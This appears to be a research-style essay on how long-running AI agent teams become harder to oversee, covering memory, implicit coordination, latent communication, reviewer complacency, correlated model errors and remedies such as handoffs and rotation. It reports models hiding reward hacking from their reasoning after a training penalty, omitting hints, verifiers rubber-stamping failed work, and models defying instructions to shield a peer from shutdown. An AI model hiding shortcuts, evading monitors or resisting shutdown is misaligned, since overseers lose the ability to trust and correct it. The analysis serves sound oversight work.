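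recorded rate = (45 + 0.6*n*) ÷ (50 + *n*)

This rate stays above 75% for 50 tasks, so the agent keeps getting work that its colleague would do better, which causes an average of 7.5 extra failures. If each result from before the upgrade counts for only a tenth as much, the rate drops to 75% after five tasks, and the average is less than one extra failure.

If a team discounts its earlier experience with an agent after an upgrade that makes no difference, it throws away good evidence and may pass over a reliable agent after two unlucky results. A note's age alone is also only a rough guide to whether it still applies. A note from last week may be useless if the model changed yesterday, while a two-year-old note about how the accounts department likes its reports may be fine. The date is most useful alongside a record of what has changed since.

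A second precaution is to record the conditions under which the team learned something. An entry such as "Agent 2 is good at testing" should include the model version, the kind of software and the tools available. After an upgrade, the team would then have reason to doubt only the entries about the old version. The esports result suggests also recording how closely the members were working together. A procedure in which two agents hand work back and forth depends on the details of the task, so the team should doubt it when the task changes, but it can probably still trust a note that a colleague prefers to hear bad news early.

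The third is to retest partner profiles after a change, before the team relies on them again. A team could give 20 tasks to an agent that used to succeed 90% of the time, and withdraw the old entry if the agent gets 15 or fewer right. An unchanged agent would fail this test about 4% of the time, and one that had fallen to 60% would pass about 5% of the time. Smaller declines are harder to catch, since an agent that had fallen to 80% would still pass almost two times in three.

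A test like this could approve the upgraded invoice agent, whose total score went up. The team needs to compare the two versions case by case and look for errors where nobody checks. It also has to keep the test tasks out of the agent's memory, because an agent that saved its old answers might score well by looking them up.

Researchers have tested parts of these rules but not the whole set. Feng and colleagues' simple directory, which gave older results less weight, did well when one agent became much more reliable than another, but that result doesn't show how much the weighting contributed. Qiao's experiment is more direct evidence for recording conditions, since agents solved more software problems with separate scores for isolated and linked ones, but those labels described the task, not the version of the agent. Lewis and colleagues came closest to testing the third rule, but they only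 told people to think about what the group knew. A retest would give an AI team actual results to think about, but a trial would have to show that it improved later choices enough to justify the time and computing power.

Keeping an agent's memories accurate, dated and properly labelled may not prevent the isolation Katz described, because the agent can still rely on them instead of looking for anything better. A designer could log how often the agent answers from memory without consulting a new source, and check whether that share grows as its memory does. The agent could also work without its old notes on a random sample of tasks. If it finds better answers that way, the notes have become a handicap even though they are accurate.

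## Why a well-coordinated team is harder to observe

A team whose members can predict one another's needs asks fewer questions, so an outsider has less to observe. Suppose two pilots who know each other well are approaching an airport, and the first officer sees that the rising wind is close to the aircraft's limit. She knows from earlier flights that the captain will soon want the weather at the alternate airport, so she looks it up and hands him a note. He reads it and says they will divert. The cockpit voice recorder captures only that decision. Two strangers would probably have said most of this aloud, and the recorder would also have captured a question, an answer and perhaps a reason.

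Requests are useful to an overseer because they show what somebody didn't know, and when. The first officer handed the captain a note about the weather before the captain asked, so the recording contains neither the request nor the information. If she had read the weather aloud instead, the recording would contain the information but still no request.

### Counting information that nobody requested

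Researchers measure this kind of coordination with the anticipation ratio:

anticipation ratio = pieces of information sent ÷ requests for information

An answer counts as information sent. A team that answers every question and volunteers nothing therefore scores 1, and a higher score means that members tell one another things before anyone asks. An invented team might change like this:

| Messages per day | Week 1 | Week 8 | Week 20 |
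|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 20 | 5 | 2 |
| Answers | 20 | 5 | 2 |
| Information volunteered | 10 | 15 | 3 |
| All messages | 50 | 25 | 7 |
| Anticipation ratio | 1.5 | 4.0 | 2.5 |

By week 8, the team sends half as many messages and its ratio has risen from 1.5 to 4. An overseer who reads everything now sees five questions a day instead of 20. By week 20, members often do what a colleague needs without sending anything. The ratio counts only messages, so it falls to 2.5 even though the team relies on prediction more than ever. The ratio can also rise for bad reasons, such as members flooding one another with useless updates or a junior member becoming too embarrassed to ask questions.

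Researchers also define the ratio differently, so scores from different studies may not be comparable. Butchibabu (2016) defines it as total communications divided by requests, and treats a value above 1 as a sign that members send more information than they request. But if the total includes the requests, the value can never be below 1. The invented team would score 2.5 in its first week by that definition.

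### The Navy experiment

In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian passenger plane for an attacking fighter and shot it down. The US Navy then paid for research on how teams make decisions under stress. As part of that research, Elliot Entin, Daniel Serfaty and colleagues at the research firm Alphatech tested whether they could train teams to coordinate implicitly. Two naval officers wrote theses about the experiment, and Entin and Serfaty's much-cited 1999 paper, *Adaptive Team Coordination*, almost certainly reports it.

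The 60 participants, all but one of them military officers, formed 12 teams of five. Each team ran a warship's simulated combat information centre, where four members tracked ships and aircraft and a leader decided how to respond. Every team played a low-stress and a high-stress scenario, then two more after training. Four teams learned to adapt their coordination to stress. Another four had the same training, and their leaders also learned to give regular summaries of the situation. The last four had no coordination training.

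Green (1994), in *The Effectiveness of Tactical Adaptation and Coordination Training on Team Performance*, explains how a summary reduces how much a team needs to talk. Once the leader has described the situation, the others need to report only what differs from that description. Silence then means that nothing has changed, although it could also mean that nobody has noticed a change. An outsider who missed the summary can't interpret the silence.

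Green concluded that the training improved performance, as Entin and Serfaty did in 1999. *Distinguishing the communication and coordination differences between superior and good teams* (Sperry, 1995) used the same data to compare the four best teams with the three weakest, regardless of their training. Two psychologists had coded the messages as the teams worked.

| Messages per minute | Best four teams | Weakest three teams |
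|---|---|---|
| Whole team | 7.67 | 6.25 |
| Leader | 3.18 | 2.03 |
| Four other members together | 4.49 | 4.22 |
| Leader to people outside the team | 1.39 | 0.99 |

Sperry had expected the best teams to rely more on implicit communication and concluded that they did, but these teams also talked more. Most of the difference came from their leaders, who sent more messages to their teams and to people outside them, such as the commander of the battle group. When stress was high, leaders' messages to outsiders rose from 0.91 to 1.52 a minute.

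This is encouraging for anyone who oversees a team, because it suggests that members can anticipate one another while still telling outsiders as much. But the evidence is limited. The comparison covers only seven teams, measured repeatedly, so the differences may be less certain than the p-values (.045 for the whole team's rate) imply. Further analysis also tended to contradict a similar finding about the total number of messages. And the teams worked together too briefly to show what happens after months.

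### Whether familiar teams need less talk

Other researchers have found that good teams talk less than poor ones. On the podcast MindWorks, the psychologist Nancy Cooke describes teams that worked out what was going on and then mentioned only the important parts. MacMillan, Entin and Serfaty (2004) call the burden of talking "communication overhead", since a message takes time from both the sender and the person who has to deal with it. Butchibabu cites earlier experiments in which teams worked faster if they switched to implicit coordination under time pressure, and in which more implicit coordination was associated with fewer errors under a heavy workload.

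These results can all be true if the amount of talk is a poor guide to how well a team is doing. *Does team communication represent a one-size-fits-all approach?* (Marlow, Lacerenza and colleagues, 2018), a meta-analysis, supports this view. In it, the quality of communication had a significantly stronger link with performance than its frequency did. Of the eight kinds of communication compared, frequency had the weakest link, whether members estimated it themselves or researchers counted it. Information elaboration, in which members contribute and work through what they know, had the strongest.

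Marlow and colleagues also found that communication and performance were more closely linked in familiar teams. They had predicted this partly because members who know one another can find the right expert without asking around. But their result doesn't show that familiar teams talk less, since it compares correlations, not message counts. The Association for Psychological Science's *Quality Beats Quantity in Team Communications* goes further than the paper's abstract, reporting that the benefit of high-quality communication did not appear in unfamiliar teams.

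An overseer therefore can't learn much from a falling message count. The oldest research groups in Katz and Allen's study also talked less, and they did worse. The remaining messages are more informative, but they may also be the hardest for an outsider to understand.

### When the wording becomes private

In 1986, the psychologists Herbert Clark and Deanna Wilkes-Gibbs had pairs of people repeatedly arrange the same cards, which were printed with abstract figures. One partner described each card so that the other could put it in the right place. The descriptions averaged about 41 words at first and about eight by the sixth round. For example, one figure was first described as looking like someone ice skating with two arms stuck out in front, and by the sixth round it was just "the ice skater".

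The short name works because both partners remember the long description. Schober and Clark (1989) found that listeners who heard only recordings of a pair's conversation matched the figures less accurately than the partner who took part. These listeners couldn't tell the speaker they were lost, so the pair moved on to shorter names once the partner was satisfied. An overseer reading a team's messages is in much the same position, and probably a worse one if she starts reading in week 20.

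Language models don't reliably shorten their messages in this way. In *Talk Less, Interact Better* (2024), Yilun Hua and Yoav Artzi tested models that could read both text and images on a similar game. Some models could follow a partner's increasingly short descriptions, but none made its own descriptions more efficient without heavy-handed instructions. Hua, Evan Wang and Artzi (2025) then trained models on examples of people forming conventions, which made the models significantly better at forming them. Agents that still send one another long, complete messages after months together may therefore do so out of a habit from training, which a developer could change to save on computing costs.

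Models can settle on a shared convention when the task rewards one. Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli (2025) repeatedly paired agents from a population and rewarded each pair for choosing the same name from a list. The whole population came to prefer one name, although each agent could see only its own recent games. The researchers supplied the names and could see which one each agent chose, so this convention was far from a private code.

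None of these experiments followed working agents for months and checked whether outsiders could still understand their messages. A simple test would be to give each week's messages to both the agent that received them and a person who had never worked with the team, and ask each what the sender wanted and why. If the agent kept answering correctly while the person got worse, the team's wording would be turning private, and a glossary would help. If both could say what the sender wanted but the person couldn't say why, the messages would be leaving out the reasons, and the agents would need to write more.

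### When agents don't use words

Agents can also exchange the numbers a model computes as it processes text. Two models from the same family can pass on these internal states without first turning them into sentences, which saves time and keeps any information the sentences would have left out.

*Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that do this. Each agent reasons in internal states and passes its working memory to the next, and only the last agent writes text. Across nine benchmarks, the method was up to 14.6% more accurate than the comparison systems, used 71% to 84% fewer output tokens and ran about four times as fast. *Cache-to-Cache* (Fu and colleagues, 2025) connects two different models with a small trained network that translates one's internal states for the other. This method beat exchanging text by about 3% to 5% and was at least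 twice as fast.

Companies that run large teams of agents have good reason to want these savings. Some of the benefit may come from inefficiency in the text-based versions, since agents that write long explanations waste tokens. The experiments also covered only single problems with checkable answers, so they don't show whether the method works for a team whose members join, leave and get upgraded at different times.

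A person reading the record of such a team could see the original request, the final answer and anything the agents did with outside tools. The steps in between would be lists of numbers. An engineer could save them, but a manager couldn't read them to find out why the team had rejected a supplier. If the final answer was wrong, it would be hard to tell which agent had made the mistake. Text makes this easier. In Chu and colleagues' experiment, readers of the record could see that an agent gave up a correct answer after reading another agent's answer.

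A team's coordination can show in what its members do, even when they don't speak. *Measuring Implicit Spatial Coordination in Teams* (2025) analyses the coordination of 34 four-person teams in a search-and-rescue task from their movements alone. Teams performed better when members specialised in different areas. Weaker evidence suggested that moderate adjustment to one another's positions worked better than very little or a great deal.

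For software agents, the equivalent would be a log of the files each agent opened, the tools it used and the changes it made. Agent memory may even make their implicit coordination easier to trace than a flight crew's. If an agent sends a colleague test results before being asked, because of a note that the colleague always wants them on Fridays, the log can show that the agent had just retrieved that note. Nobody can look up on which of forty flights the first officer learned to hand over the weather. But a log doesn't always show why an agent acted, and it would be less helpful if the agent's prediction came from its weights, as when two copies of one model divide up a task the same way without discussing it.

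### When training removes the explanation

In the cases so far, agents write less because their partners don't need more or because using internal states takes less compute than writing. A model may also stop mentioning something because its training penalised it for doing so. This is more worrying because the omitted information may be exactly what an overseer would want to know.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a training run in which this seems to have happened. The run included a penalty for reward hacking, where a model finds a shortcut that earns a high score without doing the task properly. For example, a coding model might write a program that recognises the test cases and prints the expected answers. The penalty accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well as to its solutions.

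During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of hacking in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer depended on the reasoning, the rate at which the model mentioned hacks stayed roughly the same.

A rough calculation shows how misleading the written reasoning became. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and 126 at the end, matching the 26% rise.

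| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts it mentioned | 89 | 80 |
| Shortcuts it didn't mention | 11 | 46 |
| All shortcuts | 100 | 126 |

Someone who counted only the shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning would think the problem had shrunk by a tenth, when it had grown by a quarter. Someone who searched for hacking vocabulary would think it had shrunk even more. The calculation relies on the signs of hacking in the solutions to track actual shortcuts, which they may do only roughly.

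In the comparison run, training alone didn't have this effect, so the penalty probably caused the change. But this was a small run that Google didn't use for any released model, so the figures don't describe Gemini 4 Argon. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the run as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

The run also involved one model's written reasoning, not messages between agents. A penalty on messages might have a similar effect. For instance, if a company scored its agents partly on how few problems they reported to one another, they might learn to report fewer problems even when they had just as many. The Google result doesn't show that this happens, but it is a reason to test for it.

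A model's reasoning can be incomplete even without such a penalty. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) added hints to test questions and looked at cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. Newer models may do better or worse, but the result shows why an overseer can't treat a missing disclosure as evidence that there was nothing to disclose.

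Some of the missing information may be recoverable from a model's internal activity. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking. It also describes probes, simple classifiers applied to internal activity, that detect it as the model works. But designers build a probe to detect something they already know about. A probe could flag a shortcut that the agent didn't mention, but it wouldn't explain why a team of agents had changed its plan.

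### Getting a quiet team to explain itself

Pilots, soldiers and hospital staff have long used routines that make people say things their colleagues may already know. These routines exist mainly to prevent mistakes within the team, but they also leave a better record for outsiders.

In a read-back, the person who receives a message repeats it and the sender corrects any mistake. Joan Barenfanger and colleagues (2004) studied 822 telephone calls in which hospital laboratories reported results. Asking for a read-back exposed 29 errors (3.5% of calls) and took about 13 seconds a call, or roughly six minutes of staff time for each error found. That time is worth spending if the error is a wrong patient's name.

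A read-back adds the receiver's version of a message to the record, so an overseer can see whether the message arrived correctly, but not whether it was true. On the Vincennes, according to Sperry, an officer passed on a report that the approaching aircraft was descending, when the display in front of him would have shown it climbing. A colleague who read that report back would only have repeated the mistake. With AI agents, exact repetition is even less informative, because a model can copy a message perfectly and still act on a different understanding of it. An overseer would learn more if the agent stated what it was about to do and which result would make it stop.

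A structured handoff requires people to cover a fixed set of topics when they pass on work. Amy Starmer and colleagues (2014) studied a programme called I-PASS at nine children's hospitals in the United States and Canada. Doctors ending a shift told the next doctor how ill each patient was, summarised the case, listed what remained to be done and said what might go wrong. The next doctor then summarised what they had heard. Medical errors fell from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, a drop of 23%, and the spoken handoff took about two and a half minutes per patient before and after.

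The study compared each hospital with its own past, so other improvements at the hospitals could have contributed. The programme also included training and observation, so a form alone might do less. Still, the items about unfinished work and what might go wrong resemble the information that Lindley and colleagues found missing when people passed on code written by an agent. An agent could fill in such a handoff in seconds at the end of each job, but someone would then have to read it, which would take most of the effort. A team could limit the reading by requiring a handoff only when work changes hands or before a step that is hard to undo.

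Scheduled briefings bring everyone's understanding up to date before an important stage of the work. Lorelei Lingard and colleagues (2008) introduced short checklist briefings before operations at a Canadian hospital. Communication failures fell from 3.95 to 1.31 per operation, and about a third of the briefings were visibly useful, for example by exposing a problem or a gap in someone's knowledge. In the other two-thirds, people presumably spent a few minutes hearing what they already knew. An outsider might learn the most from those briefings, because a familiar team would otherwise have had no reason to say any of it.

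Briefings can also do harm. Sperry describes an earlier experiment in the Navy programme in which team members heard their leader's current assessment of the situation. They needed less explicit coordination, but their error rate went up. Members may have deferred to the leader's view instead of reporting what they saw. As a precaution, each member could write down an assessment before the leader speaks. With AI agents, software could enforce that order and save every answer, so the overseer would see where the agents had disagreed.

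These routines were designed for people who leave things out because they assume everyone knows them. If agents have developed private wording, a handoff helps only if an outsider can understand it, so the team should occasionally give one to someone who has never worked with it and see whether that person can continue the work. If training has taught a model not to mention its shortcuts, it may leave them out of a handoff form too. Developers would have to stop penalising models for disclosing shortcuts, and overseers would have to compare what the agents write with what they did.

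## Whether members of a settled team still check one another

A handoff or a briefing makes a team safer only if somebody questions what it contains. Members of a settled team may be good at this because they know one another's usual mistakes and can tell when a colleague acts out of character. They may also be more willing to speak up, as the Wipro engineers were with a manager they already knew, and as clinicians in the better ICU teams were when they took information from the AI.

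Familiarity can also have the opposite effect. If a colleague's work has been right for months, it is reasonable to check less of it. But the colleague may change, and someone who has stopped looking won't find out. Suppose a reviewer looks at a random share *s* of the work and catches every error in it. On average:

errors missed before the first catch = (1 − *s*) ÷ *s*

If a team member checks half of a colleague's work at random, on average one error gets past her before she catches one, and if she checks only 5%, 19 do. The colleague's error rate doesn't change these averages, because a colleague who makes more errors only reaches the same number sooner.

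Both predictions can hold for the same team, because familiarity may make members better at noticing problems when they check one another but also make them check less often.

### How often people look

Psychologists call this decline in checking "complacency" and have studied it in people who monitor automated systems. In a 1993 experiment by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, people flew a simulated aircraft while an automated system monitored the engines and sometimes missed a fault. They caught far fewer of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it kept changing. People who only had to monitor the system didn't have this problem. In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that both experts and novices become complacent, and that simple practice doesn't prevent it.

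Something similar seems to happen when people approve an AI agent's actions. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask for permission before it runs a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. Most are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't show carelessness. But in a test with 1,053 paid professional testers, a research vendor replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

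That decline happened within a single session. The result may overstate the problem, because the testers weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose. The testers who got through 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest.

An automated classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), and the share it blocked didn't fall in longer sessions. The testers rejected six of the 116 commands it missed. If people behaved the same way with the classifier running, adding a person to approve every command would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. Anthropic doesn't report how many safe commands the classifier blocked in this test, which matters because a classifier strict enough to catch more unsafe commands also tends to interrupt more safe ones.

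Reviewers of finished code also approve more of it as they gain experience. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI agents' code on GitHub over about seven months. From the first half of each person's reviews to the second, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Comments on particular lines fell from 1.01 per review in the earliest reviews to 0.79 in the latest. In the same projects, approval of code written by people fell over a similar period, so reviewers weren't just becoming more lenient in general.

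Yu and colleagues think habit explains the rise in approvals better than justified trust does, because the people who approved more also commented less. But justified trust would produce the same pattern, since a reviewer who finds nothing wrong has little to comment on, however carefully she has read the code. The agents received updates during the study, and the researchers had no measure of whether the agents' code improved, so we can't tell whether the rise in approvals was justified.

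Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has evidence for both predictions. New users of Claude Code let it work without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.) Anthropic suggests that experienced users have switched from approving every step to watching and intervening when necessary.

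That is plausible, though experienced users may also give Claude longer jobs, which leave more time to interrupt. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because Claude was slow or doing too much (17%). People who interrupt for these reasons are paying attention to the work, but they might still miss a dangerous command.

### What auditors do about familiarity

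Accountants have dealt with this problem for much longer, because an auditor may check the same company's accounts for years. The code of ethics of the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA, 2025) lists familiarity as a threat to an accountant's judgement. After a long or close relationship with a client, an accountant may become "too sympathetic to their interests or too accepting of their work".

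IESBA's main remedy is to replace people. Under its *Changes to the Code Addressing the Long Association of Personnel* (2017), the partner who leads the audit of a listed company or similar organisation can serve for seven years and must then stay away for five. IESBA also acknowledged, in an earlier draft of the rules, that familiarity with a client's business, managers and controls improves the audit and helps the auditor find the risky areas.

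It is unclear how much rotation helps. Gipper, Hail and Leuz studied US public companies from 2008 to 2014 in *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*. Their sample covered 3,300 clients and 2,385 mandatory changes of lead partner, according to CPA Practice Advisor. On average, they found no evidence that audits got worse the longer a partner stayed, and little evidence that a new partner brought a fresh look.

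This is good evidence that a few years of familiarity did no great harm under existing US rules. But those rules limited lead partners to five years, so the study can't show what happens when a partner stays for 15. Partners also knew that a successor would soon see their work, which may have kept them careful.

Changing the whole audit firm may do more than changing only the partner. *Fresh-look effect of audit firm and audit partner rotations*, a 2024 European study, found that a new firm brought a fresh look, while practical arrangements within firms might limit what a new partner can change. Partners at one firm share its training and methods, and often the rest of the audit team. If this overlap explains the difference, replacing an AI checker with a fresh copy of the same model might achieve little. Florio's *A structured literature review of empirical research on mandatory auditor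 rotation* covers 128 studies, but the decades-old debate remains unsettled.

Rotation also adds work for audit firms. Gipper and colleagues found that audit hours rose and fees fell after a mandatory change of partner. Firms also had the next partner shadow the current one before taking over. The change appeared more disruptive when several members of the audit team started at the same time.

### Whether AI agents catch one another's mistakes

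AI agents can be poor checkers even when they have no history together. In *TeamBench*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave three agents separate jobs on software and data tasks. A planner read the full requirements, an executor did the work from a shorter brief and the planner's messages, and a verifier checked the result against the requirements. Operating-system permissions kept each agent to its own job, and an automatic grader tested the work.

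When verifiers gave a verdict on work that failed the grader's tests, they approved it 49% of the time. The rate ranged from 36% for GPT-5.4 Mini to 77% for Gemini-3 Flash. Many verifiers never gave a verdict, and counting those cases as non-approvals lowers the overall rate to 22%. Some verifiers approved the work without inspecting the evidence, and others repeated the executor's claim that it was finished. In a separate comparison using one model, teams scored 5.5 points higher without a verifier.

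These verifiers ran on smaller, cheaper models and could read the code but not run it. A stronger verifier that can run its own tests should do better. The agents also had no shared past, so familiarity can't explain their leniency, and the experiment doesn't show whether familiarity would make them more lenient.

People who worked with the agents also approved quickly. In 17 sessions that paired one person with two agents, the median session took three minutes and two actions, compared with a median of 11 minutes for people who did the tasks alone and 26 for teams of three people. Sixteen of the 17 sessions ended with a pass, and the automatic grader gave that work an average partial score of 79%. Some of what looks like complacency in long-term users may therefore be present from the first day.

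A model may also favour work that resembles its own. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that model judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves. This extends a 2024 finding by Arjun Panickssery and colleagues that models prefer their own writing. A verifier with this bias could be lenient towards a copy of itself even if the two had never worked together.

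Some evidence suggests that a cooperative history adds to the leniency. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that leading models sometimes acted against their instructions to protect another model from shutdown, and did so more when that model had a cooperative past. The researchers only described this past to the models, so a file that passes on knowledge may also create loyalty. But they designed the tests to look for this behaviour, and the results don't show how often it happens in ordinary work.

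### When two models make the same mistake

Even a strict and impartial checker will miss an error that it would have made itself, as the two copies did in the ten-link example. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula to show how much this matters. If two models accept shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of the false claims they see, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then:

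share of false claims both accept = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

The first part is the overlap we would expect if the models' errors were independent. The second is the extra overlap that occurs because the models tend to fail on the same claims.

Researchers tested 15 open-weight models on five sets of claims, using the models' answers and probes that predict from internal activity whether a claim is true. With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from .36 to .26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of probe, that share was slightly higher for mixed pairs (8.9%) than for pairs from one family (8.4%).

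An invented example shows why a lower correlation can make so little difference. A company has a model that accepts 20% of false claims, and it is choosing a second model to check the first.

| Checker | False claims it accepts | Correlation with the first model | False claims both accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same family | 20% | .36 | 9.8% |
| Different family, equally accurate | 20% | .26 | 8.2% |
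| Different family, less accurate | 25% | .26 | 9.5% |
| Same family, more accurate | 10% | .36 | 6.3% |

A checker from a different model family helps a little if it is as accurate as one from the same family, but a small loss of accuracy cancels most of the benefit. The best choice here is the more accurate checker from the same family. The models in the study judged a fixed list of claims, and Gorbett and colleagues note that errors may be more correlated when one model judges what another has written.

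As models improve, they make fewer mistakes, but a second model may be less likely to catch the ones that remain. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated between models with the same developer or base architecture, and between models that were individually more accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* likewise found that models' mistakes became more similar as their capability rose.

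Adding more checkers doesn't help much when their errors are correlated. The usual estimate of how many independent votes *n* judges are worth is:

effective votes = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of .39 among nine model judges, which made them equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 combinations of model and prompt had an average correlation of .36 and were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. At that correlation, adding more judges could not raise the equivalent above about 2.8 (1 ÷ .36).

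Choosing judges from different families helps more in this case. The correlation in *SynthAVE* was .53 within families and .34 across them, so 21 judges would be worth about 1.8 independent votes if they all came from one family and 2.7 if they all came from different ones, which is still far fewer than 21. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were worth about 3.5, and that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed didn't eliminate shared errors.

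### One wrong entry in a shared memory

Models that would otherwise make different mistakes can make the same one if they read the same note. Suppose an agent misreads a contract and writes in the team's shared memory that a supplier accepts returns for 90 days, when the real limit is 30. A second agent plans orders around the 90 days. A third writes a summary for the manager, and a fourth checks the summary against the memory and finds that they match. If each agent saves its conclusion, the memory then contains four entries that support the wrong limit. A fifth agent would see what looks like more evidence than the second one had, although nobody has looked at the contract again.

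The agents' agreement is worth much less than it seems. Suppose that any agent reading the contract has an 80% chance of choosing correctly between 30 and 90 days, and that both limits seemed equally likely beforehand. If five agents read it independently and agree, the probability that they are right is:

.8⁵ ÷ (.8⁵ + .2⁵) = 99.9%

If one agent reads the contract and the other four rely on its note, the probability is still 80%.

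People also repeat one another's mistakes, but someone on a human team might remember the contract differently and object. When every agent uses the same store, that disagreement may not arise.

Correcting the mistake also takes more than changing the original entry to 30 days. The order plan and the summary will still be based on 90, and an agent may find those first.

### Why a valued member is harder to remove

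When a check finds something suspicious, an overseer may need to pause an agent while somebody investigates. This will cost more if the team's performance depends on that agent in particular. On cost alone, pausing is worthwhile when:

probability of a fault × harm if the agent continues > cost of pausing

Suppose a faulty agent would do damage that takes 100 days of work to repair. If pausing the agent loses two days of work, the overseer should pause it whenever the chance of a fault is above 2%. If the team has come to depend on the agent and a pause loses ten days, the threshold rises to 10%. Even a rational overseer would then let the agent keep running at a 5% chance of a fault, which would once have been enough to pause it. In practice, people may hesitate even longer, because the lost work is certain and the fault is only possible.

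This is an inference from human teams. The professional gamers who changed teams did worse at first, as did the teams they joined, and auditors worked longer hours after a change of partner. There seems to be no direct test of whether AI teams become harder to interrupt as they gain experience together. The closest is a comparison in which Kim and colleagues removed the verifier and the score went up, but those agents had no shared history to lose because they had not worked together before.

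AI agents may also be easier to replace than people, since a company can start a new agent and give it the old one's notes. That works well if the old agent has broken down, but a fault caused by its notes or its model will recur in a new agent that uses the same ones. Switching to a different model with no notes would be safest, but the team would also lose the most knowledge that way.

### Keeping the checks independent

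The possible remedies protect against different failures, so a team may need more than one.

| Remedy | What it protects against | What it costs in coordination |
|---|---|---|
| A checker from another model family | Some shared errors and favouritism | The checker may misread the team's conventions |
| New checkers, same workers | Checkers who have stopped looking closely | Each new checker has to learn the work |
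| A record of where each memory came from | One source that looks like several | Agents have more to write and read |
| Practice runs without one member | Dependence on that member | The team works more slowly during the run |

A company considering the first remedy should measure candidate models' accuracy on its own work before choosing by family. Kim and colleagues found that a team with a Google planner and an Anthropic executor and verifier passed 26.7% of tasks for about $21, while an all-Anthropic team passed 22.7% for about $40. This supports mixing models to save money, but not using independent checkers, because the executor and verifier came from the same company.

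Giving the checker evidence that the workers didn't use may help more. A checker that reads the original contract can catch the 90-day mistake even if it is a copy of the agent that relied on the note. Asking about opposites can also expose some errors when nobody knows the answer. If a checker agrees that the limit is more than 60 days and, when asked separately, that it is 60 days or less, one of its answers must be wrong. This method won't expose a checker that is consistently wrong. Gorbett and colleagues use such contradictions to estimate the minimum overlap between two models' errors.

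Yu and colleagues suggest rotating the people who review agents' code. Keeping the same workers together preserves most of the team's knowledge of how to collaborate, though a new reviewer won't know each agent's usual mistakes. The audit results suggest the benefit could be small, and that overlap between the old and new reviewers would make the change easier. Rotation matters less for an AI checker that keeps no memory of earlier reviews. The classifier in Claude Code didn't get more lenient over a session, and an identical copy would miss the same problems.

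Before rotating anyone, a company could test whether its reviewers still check the work by occasionally adding harmless errors and counting how many they catch, much as airports show security screeners images of fake weapons. The errors would also make the agents seem less consistently reliable, which may help keep reviewers alert, as changing reliability did in the 1993 experiment.

A record of sources would show whether the agent that wrote a memory had read the original document or only another agent's note. The fifth agent could then see that all four entries about returns come from one reading of the contract. After correcting a mistake, the team could also find everything that depended on it. The record wouldn't show whether the first reading was right, so someone would still have to check the contract before a large order. Checking every source every time would remove much of the benefit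 of a memory, so it makes sense to check only before decisions that are hard to reverse.

Practice runs have a precedent in banking. US regulators have long encouraged banks to make staff take two consecutive weeks off each year, partly because whoever covers for them may discover fraud. A team could similarly pause one agent for a day and compare the amount of work it finishes with the amount it finishes on a normal day. The overseer could then estimate how much a real pause would reduce output, and the team could write down whatever only the missing agent had known. The stand-in should also check some of the absent agent's recent work against the original sources, because it could repeat the same errors without any drop in output.
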